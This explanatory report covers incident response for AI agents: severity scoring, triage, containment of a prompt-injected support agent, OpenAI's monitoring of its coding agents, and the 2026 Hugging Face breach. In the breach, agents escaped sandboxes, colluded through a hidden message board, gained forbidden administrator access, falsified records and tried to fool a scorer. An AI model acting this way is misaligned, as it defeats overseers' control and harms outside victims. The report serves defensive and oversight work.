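| Exposed Giants | High | Low | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Low | High | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Low | Low | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | High | High | 11% |

The support agent would probably be an Exposed Giant. Keeping the three measures separate is an advantage over AIVSS because a buyer can see whether an agent is easy to attack, dangerous once taken over, or both. Adversa also recommends rating each agent twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it, which shows a difference that a single vendor score can't.

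Adversa's single overall score is less useful for ranking risks. It is higher for powerful agents with strong defences and lower for limited agents, even well-defended ones. That may suit a buyer who wants a capable agent, but a company whose agent only needs to read mail should prefer the limited one. Adversa also says the only way out of the Exposed Giants group is to add defences, because cutting the attack surface would remove what makes the agent valuable. For the support agent, however, narrowing the build token's permissions would remove almost all the risk and keep the useful work.

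Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, and that a sandbox cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. Both figures describe relationships between Adversa's own scores, not measured losses. If the scoring rules add points to the blast radius for running tools, some of the 76% is a result of those rules.

The ratings also depend on what vendors publish. Public evidence supported only 17% of the credit that Adversa gave for defences. The ratings could therefore be too low for vendors with good private controls and too high for vendors with persuasive marketing. Adversa warns that an agent may have no known flaws only because nobody has examined it.

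### Are the scores right?

The main objection to AIVSS and Adversa's ratings is that no one has shown that either matches real losses. EPSS is tested much more strictly, because its developers check its forecasts against recorded attacks. An equivalent test of AIVSS would involve scoring many agent findings and checking a year later whether those with higher scores had led to larger losses.

OWASP supports AIVSS with a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten risk categories. They put access control failures first, followed closely by attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest score of OWASP's worked examples, at 7.1. The example arguably describes a mild attack, and voters probably imagined worse ones. If so, the score for one scenario is a poor guide to its category.

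OWASP also notes that the survey's average ratings were close together, spanning only 31% of the possible range, and takes this as support for a scoring method with many weighted factors. The narrow range may also reflect disagreement among respondents, because averages bunch in the middle when people disagree. The formula also doesn't weight its ten factors.

Krisper's objection to arithmetic on labels applies to adding up the factors. Nothing shows that the step from no memory to session memory is as large as the step from session memory to permanent memory, or that either is equal to a step in autonomy. OWASP partly accepts this, saying that the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning and telling users not to average them, but its formula adds and multiplies the labels.

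Assessors may also disagree on an AIVSS score. It starts from a CVSS score, which experienced people often disagree about, and adds ten more judgements. If two assessors differ by half a point on four factors, their scores for the support agent's flaw will differ by about 0.9.

Even OWASP, which designed the system, didn't settle on stable scores for its own examples. Versions 0.5 and 0.8 share nine factors, under slightly different names, and mostly describe the same ten scenarios. Of the 90 factor scores, 40 changed between versions, and 37 of those went up. For example, the booby-trapped library's opacity score went from 0 to 1, although the scenario was essentially the same. These changes don't measure agreement between independent assessors, because the same project produced both sets of scores and had revised its definitions.

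OWASP presents AIVSS as unfinished. It calls the 0.67 limit on credit for defences provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. It also describes the scores as one of many inputs to a decision. This caution is reasonable because public records of agent incidents are still too few and too incomplete to calibrate a score.

Until better data exists, the ten factors are more useful as a checklist than as numbers to add up. A team that works through them will know whether its agent acts alone, what its tools can change and whether anyone can trace its actions. The team can then use those answers to estimate frequency and reach.

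## Triage and containment during an incident

A team ranking its findings estimates how often each problem is likely to happen. When an alert comes in, the problem is either already happening or it isn't, so the team instead judges how likely the alert is to be real, and then how fast the damage is growing. Frequency matters again after the incident, when the team estimates how likely the problem is to recur.

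### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a month, and 10 of them are real attacks. An automated filter checks every alert. It flags 99% of the real attacks, but it also flags 1% of the harmless alerts by mistake:

- real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- harmless alerts flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The filter flags about 110 alerts, and only 9% of them are real attacks. Before any checking, harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than real attacks. The share of alerts that are real before checking, here 0.1%, is called the base rate.

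| Filter | Alerts flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 1% false alarms | 110 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, with 1% false alarms | 110 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, with 0.1% false alarms | 20 | 50% |
| Two independent filters like the first, both of which must flag the alert | 11 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms improves the result far more than catching every attack, which barely helps. The last row assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they read the same logs.

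The first filter is still useful. If each alert takes a person 15 minutes to check, it saves the company nearly 2,500 hours a month. But there is a 39% chance that the first ten flags a person opens will all be false, and after ten false alarms in a row, they may read the eleventh less carefully.

### How fast the damage is growing

Suppose the company confirms two incidents on the same morning. Yesterday an employee emailed a list of 20,000 customers to the wrong address. A minute ago, somebody hijacked the company's AI support agent, which has copied 6,000 records and is still copying 100 a second.

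The employee's mistake has exposed more than three times as many records as the agent, but the team can now do little about it except ask the recipient to delete the list. The agent will pass that total in less than two and a half minutes. The agent should come first, because triage should depend on how much harm the team can still prevent.

An incident's current speed can also be a poor guide to what happens next. An intruder who reads records slowly may find a password in one of them that opens a much larger system. The team therefore needs to know what the compromised component can access, as well as what it has accessed so far.

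### Incident severity levels

An incident severity level, such as Sev 1, sets who responds to an incident and how fast. Unlike the severity of a finding, it can change several times in an hour as the team learns more. The company with the support agent might use three levels:

| Level | Example | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Sev 1 | The agent is copying customer records | The on-call engineer, an incident commander and a lawyer respond at any hour |
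| Sev 2 | The agent obeyed a hidden instruction, but a network block stopped the data from leaving | A security engineer responds within an hour |
| Sev 3 | The filter caught a hostile message before the agent read it | Somebody looks at it on the next working day |

NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, doesn't prescribe levels like these. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the current version, SP 800-61r3 of 2025, as a guide for every organisation's incident response team. The previous version, from 2012, suggested rating an incident by its effects on services and information and by how hard recovery would be. The 2025 version is more flexible, organising the work under six broad functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and leaving each organisation to set its own procedures.

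CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System gives each incident a score from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a priority level from Baseline to Emergency. The score is a weighted average of eight factors. Three come from the 2012 guide, and the other five include who the attacker seems to be, how deep into the network they have got and whether other industries depend on the victim. CISA designed the system to compare incidents across the country, so an attack that closed one dentist's office for good could still score low. Averaging can also hide an extreme rating on one factor when the others are mild.

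The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends triage by severity, blast radius, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers or patients. Regulatory exposure can raise the priority of a small incident. For example, a leak of 200 patients' notes may start a legal deadline for reporting, while a leak of 20,000 product reviews may not. The framework doesn't explain how to combine these four criteria.

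It is more specific about who decides. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and AI engineers do the technical work. Lawyers give advice before the model goes offline. One of the framework's sample procedures, for prompt injection, also matches the response to the source of the hostile instruction:

- If a user typed it, the system suspends that user's session and asks a person to review it.
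- If it came from a retrieved document, the system filters out the document or checks it more strictly.
- If it is in the agent's own settings, the system takes the agent offline.

This order makes sense because an instruction in the agent's settings affects everyone who uses the agent, while one typed by a user may affect only that user's session.

### One hijacked agent, from alarm to recovery

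Suppose the support agent still holds both its support and build tokens. At 02:10 it reads a hostile email and starts copying records to an outside address. At 02:12 an alarm goes off because the agent is reading more than its usual few dozen records a minute.

**Scoping.** The on-call engineer has to find out what the agent could reach and what it did reach. The blast radius is an upper limit of 2.05 million records, but according to the logs the agent has used only the support token, so the number it has reached is much lower for now. This step is quick if somebody has already mapped the agent's access. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers during incidents, says in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that often nobody has. He reports that the accounts and tokens AI systems create never appear in the inventories that responders work from.

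**Revoking credentials.** At 02:16 the engineer cancels both tokens. By then the agent has copied 36,000 of the 50,000 records in the support database and would have finished about two minutes later. Stopping the agent's program would not have been enough, because the attacker might have copied a token. The engineer cancels the build token too, although the agent hasn't used it. If the logs had shown a deployment, the engineer would also have had to remove the new code and change the main database's password.

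The engineer cuts the agent's network connection, blocks the outside address and moves the hostile email out of the mailbox. Other copies of the agent may read the same mailbox, so the engineer pauses them as well.

The engineer can cancel the token first, since that destroys no evidence, then save the agent's memory and logs, and shut the program down last. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, which is good advice for a slow incident, but if the copies took ten minutes here, the agent would get through the whole support database in the meantime. The saved records should include the prompts, raw output, tool calls and model version. Running the agent again can't replace them, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

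To recover, the company clears the hidden instruction from any notes the agent saved, rebuilds the agent from a known good version and issues new tokens with narrower rights. It also searches the 36,000 records for passwords and keys, as Drift's customers had to do, and replaces any it finds. Before the agent goes back to work, the team sends it the hostile email again in a test environment. The Coalition for Secure AI advises restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual, and holding a review within one to two weeks.

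### What stopping an agent costs

Saul warns that containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and reverting to an older model can break services built on the newer one. He gives no figures, but his team sees many such incidents.

Each way of containing the support agent also stops some legitimate work:

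| Action | What it prevents | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the build token | Deployments by the agent | Corrections to the help pages |
| Cancel the support token | Reading customer records | Replies that need a customer's details |
| Pause the agent | Anything the agent does itself | All automatic replies |
| Shut down the build system | Deployments with any stolen token | Every programmer's releases |
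| Take the production server offline | Harm from code already planted there | The live product |

The engineer can start at the top and move down only as far as the evidence requires.

A rough calculation shows how sure the engineer should be before acting. Suppose pausing the support agent costs $20 a minute in delayed replies. If a thief really has hijacked it, each minute of copying costs $6,000, at $1 a record. If p is the probability that the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile when

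p × $6,000 > $20, so p > 0.33%

The average flag from the company's filter has a 9% chance of being real, which is 27 times the threshold, so the engineer should pause the agent before investigating, even though the alert is probably false.

Suppose an alert suggests that another agent, halfway through moving customer orders between databases, has been hijacked. Stopping it would leave some orders duplicated and others missing, and repairing them would cost $30,000. Checking the alert takes five minutes, in which a hijacked agent could do $30,000 of damage. With a 9% chance that the alert is real, waiting costs $2,700 on average, compared with $30,000 for stopping the agent, so the engineer should check first.

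The engineer may have a third option, which is to block the agent's outgoing connections. If that costs only $300, it is worth doing when the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. The agent can then finish moving the orders, and no data leaves while the engineer investigates. The block wouldn't protect the orders from deletion.

Responders are unlikely to weigh containment options well in the middle of the night, so Saul recommends writing a decision tree for each component in advance. The tree would list the containment options, the business impact of each, and who may accept that impact. He would base the choice of approver on the size of the business impact, not on technical severity alone.

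### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each conversation after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The monitor categorizes each conversation and rates its severity within 30 minutes, and it sends suspicious ones to people for review.

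Over five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues its own hidden plan.

If the total was 20 million runs, a moderate alert came up about once in 20,000 runs. With no top-level alerts in that many runs, their rate is probably below one in 6.7 million. The behaviour itself could be more common, because the monitor may miss cases. If it caught only one case in 100, the behaviour could happen as often as once in 67,000 runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use.

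OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. That is a fairly easy test, because employees tend to report what they notice, and an agent that hid its behaviour well might escape both the employees and the monitor. The monitor is also one of OpenAI's own recent models, so it may share blind spots with the agents it watches. OpenAI runs older models as monitors too, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

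The published figures don't include how many of the 1,000 alerts were real problems, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much time the reviewers spent on false alarms or compare the monitor with the filter in the earlier example.

Slow reviews also limit containment. A review that arrives up to 30 minutes after a conversation ends can help prevent the next incident, but an agent copying 100 records a second could take 180,000 in that time. OpenAI says faster reviews could eventually check actions before an agent takes them.

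The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the coding traffic, but that figure applied only to internal coding agents. Four months later, agents in a different part of the company, where the monitors weren't running, caused a much more serious incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resulted from OpenAI's tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, with some usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out onto the internet and communicated with one another through a channel they weren't meant to have.

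OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
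| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
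| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, begins containment and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of connected machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used an outside company's customer account for storage. Separately, they gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

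OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to more than 1,000 records of what individual agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal software service. Judged by its permissions alone, each agent would have had a small blast radius, but the shared service combined those radii by connecting the agents to one another and to the internet.

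OpenAI's decisive alarm came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and was about activity on OpenAI's own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had found and contained the attack by itself.

The alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is the more instructive one. It was real, and the staff who investigated it correctly linked it to a test in which agents were using the message board, but they underestimated how much harm could follow. The agents already had administrator access to a service that many other agents used, and stopping one test would have taken little effort.

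Information also didn't reach the right people. The leaders who handled the 5 July response didn't understand the importance of the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

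In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and shut down six programs the agents had started. OpenAI then blocked the test from running anywhere and initially cut off all outgoing network access for that kind of research.

By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI took nine days to stop every copy, partly because it didn't start with a complete list of them. It is now building tools to find and stop tests by type across the company.

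On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and research delays, but it hasn't published an amount. The total must be far larger than the cost of stopping one test on 27 June.

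METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders rely on. Both can be true if OpenAI kept separate logs that the agents couldn't reach. Responders should collect evidence from such logs and verify the agent's own record before relying on it.

METR's investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

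### Will it happen again?

OpenAI's repair in early July shows how hard it is to judge the chance of recurrence. Staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by another route. The repair had closed one route without changing the agents' reasons to look for others.

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for stopping when they encounter one, therefore seems more likely to prevent a repeat than closing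 one more gap in the sandbox.

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for looking there.

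OpenAI has also tested its models with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. In experiments it calls preliminary, it found that each agent's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than 100-fold. The number of incidents may fall by less, because the agents' failures are not independent. One agent that finds a way out can tell hundreds of others, as happened in July.

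According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company usually has to decide whether to restart long before then.

Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default if a pause causes little disruption. In the case of the 27 June alarm, staff had already established that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required them to stop the test.

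The rule suits incidents that develop over days. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone has to pause it. The support agent would finish copying its database in under nine minutes. OpenAI plans to move towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so catching it in hindsight is an easier test than catching a new one.

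### A notice that took 84 days

OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began. It notified Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health insurance, 84 days after an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

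A victim that is notified late can lose its evidence. The article says access logs are typically kept for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left after the notice to save its records from the day of the breach. Google took about four months to confirm that a model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs from the breach would have been deleted.

Delay also affects containment. Only the developer can stop its agent, but only the victim can check its own systems for signs of data theft, new accounts and anything else the agent left behind. Hugging Face could do this promptly because it had noticed the attack itself, but a victim that hasn't noticed can't start until somebody tells it.

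### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI, so an "SI agent" is an AI agent.

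The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. They define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one. A control incident doesn't have to affect anybody outside the company, so OpenAI probably had one in late June, when its agents took over an internal service, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

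The practices for handling an incident resemble the steps for the support agent. The National Law Review summarises them:

- save the model, its logs and the actions that the system refused;
- shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents;
- cancel any credentials the agents accessed, and rebuild the systems they compromised;
- before restarting, check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
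- notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if they weren't the final target.

Pausing similar agents would have helped in July, when the copies shared both a model and a message board. Replaying an incident is useful but tests only the route the agents took last time. A replay of the June incident could have succeeded on 7 July, and the agents would still have escaped by the new route a day later.

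The agencies also recommend designing recovery so that it doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. This matters when an incident happens during training, because the model may learn from the outcome. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their tasks, and that this may have made its models more likely to do so later.

The agencies ask companies to set up severity scoring for both incidents and near-misses. They mention the agent's actions and the effect on other systems as factors, and say that some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents. But they don't provide a scale, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until they publish a scale, each company has to invent its own. Companies may then score the same incident differently, which would make it hard to compare them or to count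 severe incidents across the industry.

Near-misses are hard to score because a company has to rate what could have happened, which depends on the agent's blast radius. On 27 June the visible harm at OpenAI was small, so a score based only on actual damage would have supported the decision to carry on.

**Prompt injection.** The agencies treat an action as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. If a hidden line in an email causes the small firm's mail agent to forward the firm's invoices, the agent is following an attacker's instruction. The agencies would not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident, but it would still be a cybersecurity incident.

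An agent that ignores its limits without any attacker needs different training or tighter controls, while one that obeys instructions in a stranger's email also needs protection from such messages. But the engineer who responds to the alarm doesn't know which has happened, and has to revoke the same access tokens in either case.

The distinction is also harder to draw when agents influence one another. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated because it thought the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission. The definition leaves unclear whether the second agent counts as an adversarial source. Companies that interpret it differently would report different numbers of control incidents for the same events.

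### Deployers and victims

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga co-founder objects that this focus leaves out most of the organisations at risk. He writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour during training or testing between July and October 2026, and puts the true total at more than 80. About half of the cases affected an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing such an agent at the time.

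He also complains that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His other complaint is that the developer only has to cancel the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel its own.

The writer made the count of 80 himself, and Mitiga sells security services to companies like these. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the practices are about training and testing. A victim can treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and use SP 800-61, as he partly recommends. His complaint about accounts and tokens is stronger, because the Drift thieves needed only stolen tokens. A company that monitored its agent's model but not how its tokens were used would have seen nothing wrong.

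He recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed agent, including its owner, access and model, and writing notification terms into contracts with agent vendors. He also recommends storing logs where the agent can't reach them and keeping them long enough that they are still available if notice of an incident arrives late. These steps cost little compared with investigating without evidence.

NIST plans to fill some of the gap by revising SP 800-61. MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology, reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. An agent that deletes a live database with no attacker involved, as Replit's did, would belong in Part B. NIST also plans to examine what AI systems should log, since responders need prompts and tool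 calls that may contain private data. It has set no deadlines for this work.
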